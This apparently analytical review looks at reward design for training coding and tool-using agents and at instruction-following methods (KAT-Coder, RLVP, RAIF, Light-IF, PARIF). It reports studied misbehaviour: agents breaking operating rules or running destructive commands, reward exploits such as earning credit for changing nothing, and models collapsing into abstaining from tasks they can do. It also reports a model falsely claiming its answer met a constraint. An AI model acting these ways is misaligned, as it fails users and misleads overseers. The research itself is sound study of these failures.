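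- Failed attempts can earn partial credit for passing some of the tests and for finding the relevant files.

The credit for finding files uses an F₂ score. It combines precision P, the share of retrieved files that are relevant, with recall R, the share of relevant files that the agent retrieves:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Recall counts for more than precision. If a bug involves two files, an agent that retrieves ten files including both scores 0.56, the same as an agent that retrieves one of the two and nothing else.

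Partial credit for tests is riskier. The pass-to-pass tests already pass in the untouched repository, so a rule that rewarded every passing test would reward an agent for changing nothing. The KwaiKAT Team limits this credit to failed attempts that make measurable progress without breaking anything, but doesn't explain how it measures this progress.

The penalties can apply to single turns. GRPO would usually penalize the whole trajectory for one bad call. The KwaiKAT Team instead uses Proximal Policy Optimization, in which a second model estimates the expected reward at each point, so the training program can penalize the turn that contains the bad call. During training, this second model also receives information the agent lacks, such as the final test results, which makes its estimates more accurate.

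A penalty on failed tool calls can punish the model for faults in the environment if the program applying it checks only whether an error occurred. In an audit of early training, about 16% of trajectories contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs. After the team brought the error rate below 2%, training collapsed roughly a tenth as often. Some of the stability of the final training run may therefore come from these repairs rather than from the reward.

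### A rubric built from failures

Programs can't easily check whether an agent tested its fix well enough or changed strategy at the right moment. For these questions, the KwaiKAT Team uses a model judge with a rubric that covers the whole trajectory.

The team wrote the rubric by reading real trajectories, including the sequence of tool calls, the environment's responses, the edits and the tests. They looked for recurring, clearly documented failures that harmed performance. For example, the agent tried to replace a string that wasn't in the file, searched with a general shell command when a specialised tool was available, or ran a test module that wasn't installed. The team turned these patterns into criteria, each with an explicit trigger, scope and reward signal.

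The criteria cover three dimensions:

- Fault diagnosis and reproduction, which includes whether the agent tried to reproduce the bug before editing.
- Verification after the fix, which includes whether it ran the relevant existing tests and then broader ones.
- Execution strategy, which includes whether it kept using wrong test commands or squeezed long programs into a single command line.

Some criteria allow exceptions. An agent that finds the true cause of a bug by reading the code, without reproducing it, is a separate case in the rubric. The criterion about relevant tests doesn't apply if the repository has none.

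An ordinary base model didn't apply this rubric strictly, so the team trained a judge by reinforcement learning. People marked which criteria each of a set of past trajectories had violated and explained why, and the team kept only labels that the evidence fully supported. If G is the set of violations that people marked and P the set that the judge reports, the judge's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{|G \cap P|}{|G|} - \lambda\,|P \setminus G| & \text{if } G \text{ is not empty} \\[1ex] 1 - \lambda\,|P \setminus G| & \text{if } G \text{ is empty} \end{cases}$$

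The fraction rewards the judge for finding real violations, and λ is the penalty for each false one. Suppose a trajectory has two violations and λ is 0.3. A judge that reports only those two scores 1.0. If it reports just one of them, it scores 0.5, and if it reports both plus a false one, it scores 0.7. If it reports eight criteria to be safe, including the two real violations, it scores 1 − 6 × 0.3, or −0.8. On a trajectory with no violations, the judge gets the full reward only if it reports nothing.

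The formula also determines how sure the judge should be before it reports a violation. In the same example, reporting a doubtful violation raises the expected reward only if the chance that it is real exceeds 37.5%. A smaller λ would lower that threshold and produce more false positives, while a larger one would produce more missed failures. The KwaiKAT Team doesn't publish its λ. It reports that the trained judge makes fewer errors from superficial keyword matching, but gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how often the judge penalises good work.

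### The evidence for KAT-Coder's penalties

The report contains no ablation of the reward and no instruction-following benchmark. KAT-Coder-V2.5 scores 65.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repository-level repair tasks, but the score reflects the entire training process, including a final stage that merges five specialised models into one.

The model card for *KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev*, a smaller open version that Kwaipilot built from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, comes closest to an ablation. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, training collapsed as early as the second epoch (a pass through the training tasks). The model had begun to make more and more parallel tool calls, sometimes over 70 in one turn. These filled its context (the text it can take into account at once) and caused many errors.

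Kwaipilot then added penalties for excessive parallel calls, failed calls, empty call blocks and repeated content, and training ran stably for ten epochs. But the stable run also used the layered reward with partial credit, which might have prevented some of the instability on its own. The evidence that the targeted behaviours became less common is more direct. Over reinforcement learning, abnormal tool labels fell from 9.34% to 0.28%, and continuous repetition within a turn fell from 0.34% to zero.

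The model card gives no instruction-following score either. It also doesn't report how many tool calls the model made before and after training. An agent can reduce failed calls by calling tools correctly or by calling them less often, and the published figures don't show which happened.

### RLVP's reward and results

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) starts with agents that make phone calls for customers, which Li's company, Pine AI, develops. Such an agent might call outside business hours or skip a required identity check to resolve a billing dispute. A reward for resolving the dispute doesn't penalise these breaches and may reinforce them if they speed up the result.

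RLVP keeps the reward for success and adds a second signal for each action. Before the action takes effect, a program examines the current state and the proposed action, and assigns

$$s_t = \begin{cases} -\lambda & \text{if the action breaks a rule} \\ +\beta & \text{if it fulfils an outstanding obligation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the rule is to read a file before overwriting it, overwriting an unread file costs λ, and reading it first earns β.

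Li and Shi explain the benefit of the extra signal with a simplified reward for a whole trajectory, R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome and Φ the score for the actions along the way. The variance of the rewards within a group is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2 \operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta \operatorname{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

When all attempts fail or all succeed, O is the same for every attempt and only the middle term remains. The model can still learn from differences in how the attempts proceeded.

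During training, RLVP normalises the two signals separately, applies the action signal only to the tokens of the relevant action, and then combines them. In one test on chains of file operations, adding the same rule rewards into a single total doubled the number of episodes (attempts at a task) needed to reach the success threshold. The full method also uses a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and fades out the action signal once the model complies.

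RLVP is compared mainly with GRPO rewarded only for outcomes. On small system-administration and customer-service tasks, the rules were to check a precondition before acting, not to repeat a request that had just been refused, and to read before changing anything. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. In models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, RLVP raised the share of episodes without a violation from near zero to about 100% without reducing task success. The agents took roughly as many actions as before, so they didn't comply by doing less.

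Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, where the agent issues real shell commands in a container and the program flags destructive ones, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. Over five runs of each method, the results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Measure | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
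| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell almost sixfold while productive actions tripled, which is strong evidence that the penalty changed what the agent did without making it passive. The evidence that the penalty does not reduce success is weaker. Both success rates are close to zero and vary widely between runs, so the data are also consistent with a loss of a fifth of all successes. Li and Shi acknowledge that the method needs testing on a model that can do the tasks.

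### How doing nothing becomes the best policy

Penalising violations can give an agent a higher expected reward for doing nothing than for attempting the task, because an agent that takes no actions breaks no rules. Suppose success adds 1 to the total reward and each violation subtracts λ from it. An agent that succeeds with probability p and commits v violations on average then has an expected reward of p − λv, compared with 0 for stopping at once. The TerminalBench agent trained only on outcomes succeeded 12.2% of the time and committed 3.71 violations per episode, so any λ above 0.033 would make its expected reward lower than that of doing nothing.

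Succeeding without violations would still earn more than either, but the model can learn this only if some of its attempts succeed that way. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two that stop at once, two that fail with one violation, and four that commit two violations. The table gives the GRPO advantages when all eight fail and when one of the four with two violations succeeds.

| Attempt | All fail, any penalty | One succeeds, penalty 0.1 | One succeeds, penalty 0.5 |
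|---|---|---|---|
| Success, two violations | none in group | +2.56 | +1.15 |
| Failure, two violations | −0.90 | −0.64 | −1.15 |
| Failure, one violation | +0.30 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Stops at once | +1.51 | 0.00 | +1.15 |

When every attempt fails, the update reinforces stopping at once more than any other behaviour. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. If one attempt succeeds and the penalty is small, stopping is no longer reinforced the most. But at a penalty of 0.5 per violation, the successful attempt's two violations cancel its reward, and the update reinforces stopping as much as succeeding.

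The process then reinforces itself. As the model stops more often, it samples fewer successes, so more groups resemble the first column. Eventually all eight attempts in a group stop and receive equal rewards, which leaves no training signal to reverse the change.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, observed such a collapse in question answering. Their model earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got 0 for declining to answer. To maximise its expected score, it should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% at λ = 1. Che and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points on average. In all three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B's median probability of answering, measured on 500 easy questions, fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten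 updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

The hard questions caused the collapse. In control runs that left out the reward signal from hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. Penalties on hard questions had trained it to decline questions in general, because the decision to answer depended on parameters shared by all questions.

The KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour, did not stop the model from going silent. The push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty are both proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, so both effects weaken as the model goes silent. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

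This experiment involved no tools, and its mix of questions was designed to meet the theory's conditions. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, but the model began to answer again after more than 6,000 updates. The experiment does show that a model can stop attempting tasks it can do, so a low number of violations is not enough to show good behaviour. Developers also need to measure how often the agent acts and succeeds.

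### Penalising actions but not lack of progress

Li and Shi's most important design rule is to penalise a specific bad action that a program can verify, and never the absence of progress. They reason that the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. They don't support this with a run that directly penalises lack of progress, and another experiment suggests that the rule is too broad.

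In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalised every step that returned an observation the agent had already seen in that episode. The penalty was 1/40 of the reward for success. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with identical settings except for the penalty. They compared the two copies after 100 training steps, in rooms that hadn't appeared in training.

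| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Distinct locations visited | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Episodes in which the agent finds the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per episode | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The penalised agent also completed more tasks. The comparison uses one run of each kind on a small model, but the penalised agent clearly explored more, which is the opposite of what Li and Shi's rule predicts.

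The difference is whether an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. In ALFWorld, a wasted step returns a familiar observation and so incurs a penalty, which the agent can avoid only by reaching a new state. Training also kept the outcome reward, which was large compared with each penalty. Li and Shi's warning applies where an agent can stop without being penalised.

Specific omissions can also be checkable. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) proposes a reward for cooperating agents that deducts 0.10 when an agent could have answered a pending request but didn't. KAT-Coder's rubric flags an agent that never runs the relevant tests after a fix. An agent can avoid that criterion by making no fix, so the core task score and the partial credit must make editing worthwhile. A penalty for an omission is therefore safer when the duty is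 specific and the agent can't escape it by stopping.

### Evidence for the other design rules

Li and Shi advise against training on a penalty alone, because success must remain the main reason to act. They tested five signals for theorem proving on Qwen3-30B, with three runs each. A penalty for invalid proof steps, with no positive reward, reduced success to roughly zero in all three runs. No run collapsed under the three signals without a penalty. When they added a credit for progress to the penalty, two runs collapsed and one reached perfect success. This is good evidence that a model can't learn from a penalty alone, but they didn't test the penalty combined with only an outcome reward.

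Li and Shi also recommend pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, since a penalty marks what to avoid but not what to do instead. In their ablations, removing the credit slowed learning and made it less stable. But the credit can also lead the model to overuse the rewarded action. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software repairs that it couldn't solve, with credits for running tests and making edits. In two runs it ended up running tests 7.6 and 12.9 times per episode, yet fixed essentially no bugs. Penalised habits such as repeating failed commands also declined, and the credits are a less direct explanation for that change.

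The remaining design rule is that the model must sometimes produce the compliant behaviour and must not be able to fake compliance. In a test of the first requirement, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. Without permission, the change failed silently. The agent never read the access file, so no reward or credit could reinforce doing so, and every method that relied on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero. After one scripted demonstration, the agent solved every held-out case.

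For the second requirement, Li and Shi had a 1.7-billion-parameter model judge its own actions instead of using the rule program. The self-judge found every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct, but after training with it, the model still averaged 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks. Training with the program left 0.38 violations per episode and reached 33% success. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the self-judge's false positives and call the program decisive in every run. But the 33% is a mean over three runs with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. The experiment is also weak evidence about KAT-Coder's judge, because the KwaiKAT Team trained that judge on human labels.

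The two systems differ on most of these points.

| | KAT-Coder-V2.5 | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour checked | Tool errors, defects in text, and engineering practice | Breaches of specific operating rules |
| Checker | Programs and a trained model judge | Programs |
| Protection for success | Most weight on passing all tests, and partial credit for failed attempts | Separate outcome reward, credit for compliance, demonstrations, and fading of the action signal |
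| Evidence | No ablation, and a two-change comparison on a smaller model | Repeated runs with and without the action signal, on small models |

KAT-Coder's approach covers more of what makes an agent useful, including qualities that no simple program can judge, such as whether testing was thorough. RLVP has much better evidence that its penalties cause the change in behaviour.

### Operating rules and instruction following

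An agent that reads "Don't call before nine" in its prompt and obeys is following an instruction. But RLVP's program checks only the state and the action, so the penalty is the same whether or not the prompt contains the rule. The model can therefore learn a fixed habit of not calling before nine, whatever the prompt says. Tests on new tasks with the same rules can't distinguish this habit from following instructions. A better test would change the rule in the prompt, for example by allowing calls from eight, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. Neither Li and Shi nor the KwaiKAT Team reports such a test.

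The access-file experiment shows that a model can learn a procedure from a demonstration after failing to follow it as an instruction. The model ignored the requirement even when the prompt stated it, and training with the rule in the prompt didn't help. After one demonstration, it complied perfectly.

KAT-Coder's penalty for failed tool calls may come closer to rewarding instruction following. The KwaiKAT Team trains with many harnesses and varies their tool names and argument formats, so the correct call depends on the description the model has just received. But Kwaipilot's results for the smaller model suggest that the skill transfers unevenly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the trained model scored 49.4 in the Claude Code harness, and the Qwen model it started from scored 29.2. In the Terminus-2 harness, the trained model scored 32.6 and the Qwen model 34.8. Each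 figure comes from one evaluation and reflects all the additional training, so the penalties may not be responsible for either result.

Li and Shi's airline experiment is the closest to ordinary instruction following. In τ-bench, an agent must obey the airline's written policy while making the change a customer wants, and the outcome reward already depends on both. Generic rules, such as confirming before a risky call, led Qwen3-4B to stop making those calls within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as not modifying a basic-economy ticket, avoided this collapse, but over 20 iterations the average training reward rose only from 0.10 to 0.35 with them, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone. Li and Shi explain that the rules can exclude forbidden changes but can't identify which of the permitted changes the customer asked for.

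## Keeping only the reasoning that improves instruction following

The rules described so far target defects that a developer has named in advance, such as mixed languages or failed tool calls. A reasoning trace without any of these defects can still be useless. For example, it may restate all four conditions in a prompt, only for the answer to break two of them. Three research groups have tried to replace such reasoning with reasoning that improves the answer. Their experiments are the most direct tests of whether cleaner reasoning makes models follow instructions better.

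### Answers with and without reasoning

In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that asking a model to reason step by step often makes it worse at following complex instructions, although it usually helps with mathematics. They tested models that normally answer directly on seven instruction-following benchmarks, including IFEval and CFBench. In one condition, the model reasoned and answered in a single output. In another, the model reasoned in response to a first prompt, and the researchers pasted that reasoning, with the original request, into a second prompt that asked for the answer. The table gives average scores.

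| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning and answer together | Answer in a second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.6 | 38.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 68.3 | 71.2 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 68.6 | 57.5 | 64.1 |

Qin and colleagues attribute the loss to shallow traces that merely paraphrase the request. The 7B model's traces averaged only 80 tokens on ComplexBench, whose instructions include sequences of tasks and conditional branches. But the traces were just as short in the two-prompt condition, which recovered 60% to 67% of the loss, so shallow reasoning explains less than half of it. Formatting may explain some of the rest. The models had to enclose the reasoning and the answer in separate markers, and early in training these markers often ended up in the answer.

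Models already trained to reason did better with reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 86.2 with its usual reasoning trace and 80.8 when the researchers inserted an empty one. For QwQ-32B, the scores were 84.2 and 67.8. An empty trace is an unfamiliar input for such models, so these differences may overstate the benefit of reasoning.

### RAIF's reward and filter

Qin and colleagues developed a training method called RAIF to make reasoning useful for instructions. For each prompt, training proceeds as follows:

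1. The model writes a group of answers with reasoning and another group with an empty trace.
2. Programs check constraints such as word counts and keywords, and a model judge checks constraints such as tone.
3. The training program compares the two groups' scores and decides whether to use the prompt.
4. If it does, GRPO updates the model on the answers with reasoning.

If an answer meets k of the C constraints that apply, its accuracy reward is

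$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } k = C \\ k/C & \text{if } 0 < k < C \\ -2 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

The total reward adds 1 if the output uses the required markers and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. C excludes constraints on branches that don't apply. For example, if an instruction asks for a poem when the input is in French and a summary otherwise, an English input activates only the constraints on the summary.

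If R̂ stands for the accuracy rewards of the answers without reasoning, the training program uses the prompt only if

$$\max_i R_{\text{acc}}^{\,i} \;\geq\; \min_i \hat{R}_{\text{acc}}^{\,i}$$

This filter's formula compares the best answer with reasoning to the worst answer without it, accepts a tie, and keeps or drops the whole group. The program skips a prompt only if every answer with reasoning scores below every answer without it. The filter therefore doesn't guarantee a causal link between every retained trace and better instruction following, although Qin and colleagues claim it does.

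### One instruction with three constraints

Suppose the instruction is "Describe a thunderstorm in three paragraphs, without commas, in the tone of a sports commentator". Programs check the first two constraints and a model judge checks the tone. To keep the example short, each group has four answers. Two of the answers without reasoning meet all three constraints and the other two meet only two, so their accuracy rewards are 2, 2, 0.67 and 0.67. The answers with reasoning do worse, though all use the markers correctly.

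| Answer with reasoning | Constraints met | Accuracy reward | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 | +0.78 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | +0.47 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | +0.47 |
| D | 0 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −1.72 |

Reasoning lowered the average accuracy reward here from 1.33 to −0.17. But the prompt still passes the filter, because the best answer with reasoning ties with the worst one without it, at 0.67. The update then reinforces A, B and C, although none of them beats any direct answer. The direct answers affect only whether the program uses the prompt, not the advantages. If all four direct answers had met every constraint, their minimum reward would have been 2 and the program would have skipped the prompt.

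A stricter filter could keep an answer only if it scored above the average direct answer. In this example it would remove all four answers, so the model would learn nothing from the prompt, not even that D is worse than the others. RAIF's lenient filter lets the model learn from that comparison, but it also keeps some answers with shallow reasoning. For instance, if a single direct answer meets no constraints, the minimum drops to −2 and the whole group passes, whatever its quality.

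### What RAIF's filter contributes

RAIF also trains the model to imitate expert responses during reinforcement learning, which Qin and colleagues call behaviour cloning. The extra loss is −log π(ỹ | x), where ỹ is a DeepSeek-R1 response, including its reasoning, and π(ỹ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to ỹ given prompt x. Imitation teaches the model to use the markers and gives it examples of structured reasoning. It also discourages answers that satisfy the constraints but read badly.

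The training set combines 13,000 new instructions with a similar number of maths problems. The next table compares RAIF with supervised fine-tuning on the same instructions. The first three columns of scores are averages over the seven benchmarks, and the last two are averages of four scores on IFBench, whose constraints didn't appear in training.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning only | RAIF | IFBench before | IFBench with RAIF |
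|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.6 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 68.6 | 59.9 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen1.5B | 39.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.4 | 41.8 | 48.6 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen7B | 65.7 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 17.5 | 23.8 |

The largest gain, 11.7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is weak evidence for the filter because fine-tuning alone produced 9.1 of those points. The three models in the lower half of the table could already reason. Fine-tuning did little for them, so their gains must come mostly from reinforcement learning or the maths problems.

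The IFEval results are less favourable. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loose score, which is the one used in the average, fell from 72.8% to 70.1% of prompts. Its strict score fell further, from 71.0% to 56.2%. The wider gap between the two scores suggests that the trained model adds unwanted text in the first or last line of its responses.

One published response shows both problems. The prompt asked for a summary without commas. The trained model's reasoning trace includes a plan to check for commas and replace them, but the answer contains more than a dozen and ends with a claim that the summary avoids them. An answer can therefore fail a check even when longer reasoning mentions the right one.

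An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separates the effect of the filter from the effect of the imitation. All versions reason before answering, and the scores are again averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Filter | Imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | 68.3 |
| Maths only | no | no | 72.1 |
| Instructions only | yes | yes | 64.8 |
| Maths and instructions | no | no | 67.9 |
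| Maths and instructions | yes | no | 71.2 |
| Maths and instructions | no | yes | 72.1 |
| Maths and instructions | yes | yes | 73.4 |

The filter adds 3.3 points without imitation and 1.4 points with it. Imitation adds more in both cases, 4.2 points without the filter and 2.3 with it. Training on maths problems alone, without the filter or imitation, raises the average by 3.8 points, while training on the new instructions without maths lowers it. The choice of data therefore matters at least as much as the filter. No run varies the reward, so its contribution is unknown.

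Even the 1.4-point gain comes mostly from one benchmark. With imitation in place, the filter raises FB-Bench, which tests how models respond to user feedback, from 56.5 to 64.5. ComplexBench rises by 1.7 points, and the other five scores are identical to within 0.01. Without FB-Bench, the average gain is 0.3 points. It is surprising that two separately trained models match so closely on five benchmarks, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A control that discards the same number of prompts at random would test whether the comparison with direct answers matters or training on fewer prompts is enough.

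### Filtering for previews and self-checks

RAIF filters reasoning during reinforcement learning, whereas Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Light-IF*, select good reasoning beforehand and train a fresh copy of the model on it. They use the term "lazy reasoning" for the same weakness, in which a model restates the constraints without checking them.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the third word of the fourth sentence must be "light" or "lights". Qwen3-32B notes the requirement and writes that it will check the article at the end. The trained model drafts the phrase "under the neon lights", counts the words and finds that the third is "neon". It then changes the sentence to begin "Under neon lights". They use the term "previewing" for planning a sentence around its constraint, and "self-checking" for testing the draft.

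To obtain examples of this behaviour, they first trained Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning with a reward for meeting constraints and another for length. If a response has length L, maximum length L_max and correctness score R_c, the length reward is

$$R_l = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if } L \geq L_{\max} \\ 2R_c\,\gamma(L) & \text{if } R_c \geq 0.2 \text{ and } L < L_{\max} \\ -\gamma(L) & \text{if } R_c < 0.2 \text{ and } L < L_{\max} \end{cases} \qquad \gamma(L) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

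A response with a correctness score of 1 gets an extra reward of 0.29 at a quarter of the maximum length and 1 at half. Response length and correctness rose together for most of training, and previews and self-checks appeared. Because training rewarded length directly, this correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the better answers.

The resulting model then answered about 20,000 prompts that an efficient language model had shown to be solvable. Wang and colleagues checked the responses for correctness, quality of thinking and fluency, and kept the best 2,000, a procedure called rejection sampling. For a second dataset, they added responses from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.6, and applied the same checks.

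The 2,000 examples provide what developers call a cold start, a short period of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more certain of each next token, which lowers its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the options. With low entropy, the model explores less during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues therefore train only on selected tokens, ranked by

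$$S_t = -\log p_t(o_t) - \alpha H_t$$

where p_t(o_t) is the probability that the model gives to the example's token, H_t is its entropy at that point and α is 0.8. This favours tokens that the model considered unlikely while being fairly sure of something else. Early in training, many of them belong to phrases that introduce a preview or a check. The later reinforcement learning also includes a term that preserves entropy. It gives partial credit for each constraint and an extra point for meeting them all, first on easy prompts and then on hard ones.

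The stages for the version without outside responses were as follows. IFEval scores average its four measures, and IFBench scores average two.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7 | 28.8 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 34.1 |
| Fresh copy after fine-tuning on the 2,000 responses | 84.7 | 36.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on easy prompts | 87.2 | 37.9 |
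| After reinforcement learning on hard prompts | 88.2 | 39.1 |

The third row is the best evidence that the selected reasoning is useful. A fresh copy trained on only 2,000 examples matched the IFEval score of the model that produced them and got a higher IFBench score. But the published comparisons don't include a copy trained on 2,000 unfiltered responses, so imitating an improved model might work nearly as well without the checks on thinking and fluency.

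The larger version, built from Qwen3-32B with the mixed dataset, improved from 38.4 to 57.5 on IFBench and from 82 to 85 on CFBench. It also improved from 23.4 to 57.5 on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. That gain is less convincing than the one on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, because more than 100 of the seed prompts for the training data came from earlier SuperCLUE evaluations.

A separate ablation keeps the cold start but changes the training methods. With ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO, the 1.7B model scored 81.9 on IFEval and 32.2 on IFBench. With both entropy-preserving methods, it scored 88.3 and 36.8. The ordinary combination did worse than the entropy-preserving cold start without any reinforcement learning, which scored 83.6 and 33.9. The result evidently depends on how the model learns from good examples as well as on the examples themselves.

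### Restoring instruction following in reasoning models

Earlier studies found that training a model to reason at length can weaken its instruction following. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite these studies in *PARIF* and try to reverse the loss without a teacher (a stronger model whose responses the trained model imitates).

The size of the loss is hard to establish. Qin and colleagues measured strict IFEval scores of 71.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 57.3% for DeepSeek-Qwen7B, a reasoning model of the same size. Mu and colleagues reported a similar 58.0% for the reasoning model but only 33.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which would make the reasoning model better. Different evaluation settings probably caused the low figure. The two models also differ in more than their reasoning training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

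PARIF's first stage uses 16,000 instructions whose constraints a program can check. For a response that meets some of m constraints, the reward is

$$r = \text{Cor} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i c_i, \qquad \lambda_i = 1 - 0.3\,p_i$$

where c_i is 1 if the response meets constraint i, and p_i is the share of attempts in the group that meet it. A constraint that every attempt meets has a weight of 0.7, and harder constraints count for more. Cor acts as a gate. It is zero if a model judge finds disfluent text or a known reward hack, and otherwise depends on how well the response answers the original question.

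Although this stage neither filters the reasoning nor rewards its length, the share of DeepSeek-Qwen7B's reasoning traces that a judge classified as deep thinking rose from 73.5% to 86.6% on IFEval and from 63.0% to 77.2% on IFBench. Responses became shorter during the same training. A reward based on the answer can thus reduce shallow reasoning in a model that already reasons, without the length reward used in Light-IF.

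The model's average over six instruction-following benchmarks rose from 48.1 to 56.5 in this first stage and to 58.3 in the second. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 70.7 to 73.0 and then to 74.6, so the first stage produced most of the gain in both models. The first stage also lowered Qwen3-8B's general reasoning average from 73.0 to 71.6, but the second raised it to 74.1, partly by adding maths problems.

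To separate the effect of the new data from that of the training method, Mu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a much larger Qwen model's responses to the same instructions. This raised the average of one score from each of the six benchmarks by 0.9 points, compared with 3.9 for PARIF, so the new instructions alone don't explain PARIF's gains. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 74.3% to 54.0%, while it was 74.5% with PARIF. PARIF still depends on larger models to write its data and judge its responses, though it doesn't imitate their answers.

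In a comparison of complete methods on DeepSeek-Qwen7B, RAIF raised the instruction-following average by 5.2 points, PARIF by 10.2, and VerIF, which has no filter that compares reasoned and direct answers, by 9.7. RAIF had the highest general reasoning score of the three, at 56.6. On Qwen3-8B, Light-IF came within a point of PARIF on instruction following but reduced general reasoning by 2.8 points. The methods use different data, so these results can't be used to rank their filters.

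PARIF's second stage directly rewards reasoning that leads clearly to the answer. After the model has written a response, the training program computes a consistency score, the average probability of the answer's tokens given the reasoning. The answer tokens receive the response's reward, r, and the reasoning tokens receive r multiplied by the consistency score. If two successful responses have scores of 0.95 and 0.75, their answers receive the same reward, but the first response's reasoning receives more. A failed response receives no reward for either part, however consistent it is.

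The score measures a connection between the trace and the answer. Swapping answers between traces for the same IFBench prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.91 to 0.80. However, a trace that ends with a full draft also makes the answer easy to predict, so a high score may indicate copying as well as careful reasoning.

An ablation on Qwen3-8B tests this reward by itself. Both versions of the second stage start from the same first-stage model.

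| Training | FollowBench | IFBench | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 67.1 | 35.0 | 68.4 | 55.8 |
| Second stage, reward for the outcome only | 67.9 | 40.5 | 71.3 | 54.8 |
| Second stage, with the consistency score | 69.2 | 39.1 | 74.5 | 56.8 |

Mu and colleagues report averages of 56.4 without the consistency score and 59.9 with it. The first figure is an arithmetic error. The four scores in that row average 58.6, so the gain is 1.3 points, not 3.5. All of the gain comes from AIME and LiveCodeBench, which test mathematics and programming. On the two instruction-following benchmarks, adding the consistency score raised the FollowBench result by 1.3 points and lowered the IFBench result by 1.4, so their average stayed at about 54.2.

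## How judge errors affect gains in instruction following

RAIF, Light-IF and PARIF all reward a model for meeting constraints, and a program or a model judge decides whether each response meets them. If the judge accepts a response that doesn't meet the constraints, training rewards the model for producing it, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

### The arithmetic of missed failures

Suppose a model produces 100 trajectories and 40 of them are bad, meaning they break at least one constraint. If a judge rejects half of the bad ones and accepts all 60 good ones, it rewards 80 trajectories, and 20 of those, or 25%, are bad.

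More generally, let b be the share of trajectories that are bad, c the share of bad ones that the judge catches, and f the share of good ones that it wrongly rejects. The bad share of all rewarded trajectories is then

$$\frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

The share of rewards that go to bad trajectories depends heavily on how hard the instructions are. If 80 of the 100 trajectories are bad, the same judge passes 40 bad ones and 20 good ones, so two-thirds of the rewards go to bad trajectories. If only 10 are bad, about 5% of the rewards do. A weak judge therefore does the most damage on hard instructions, where the model has the most to learn.

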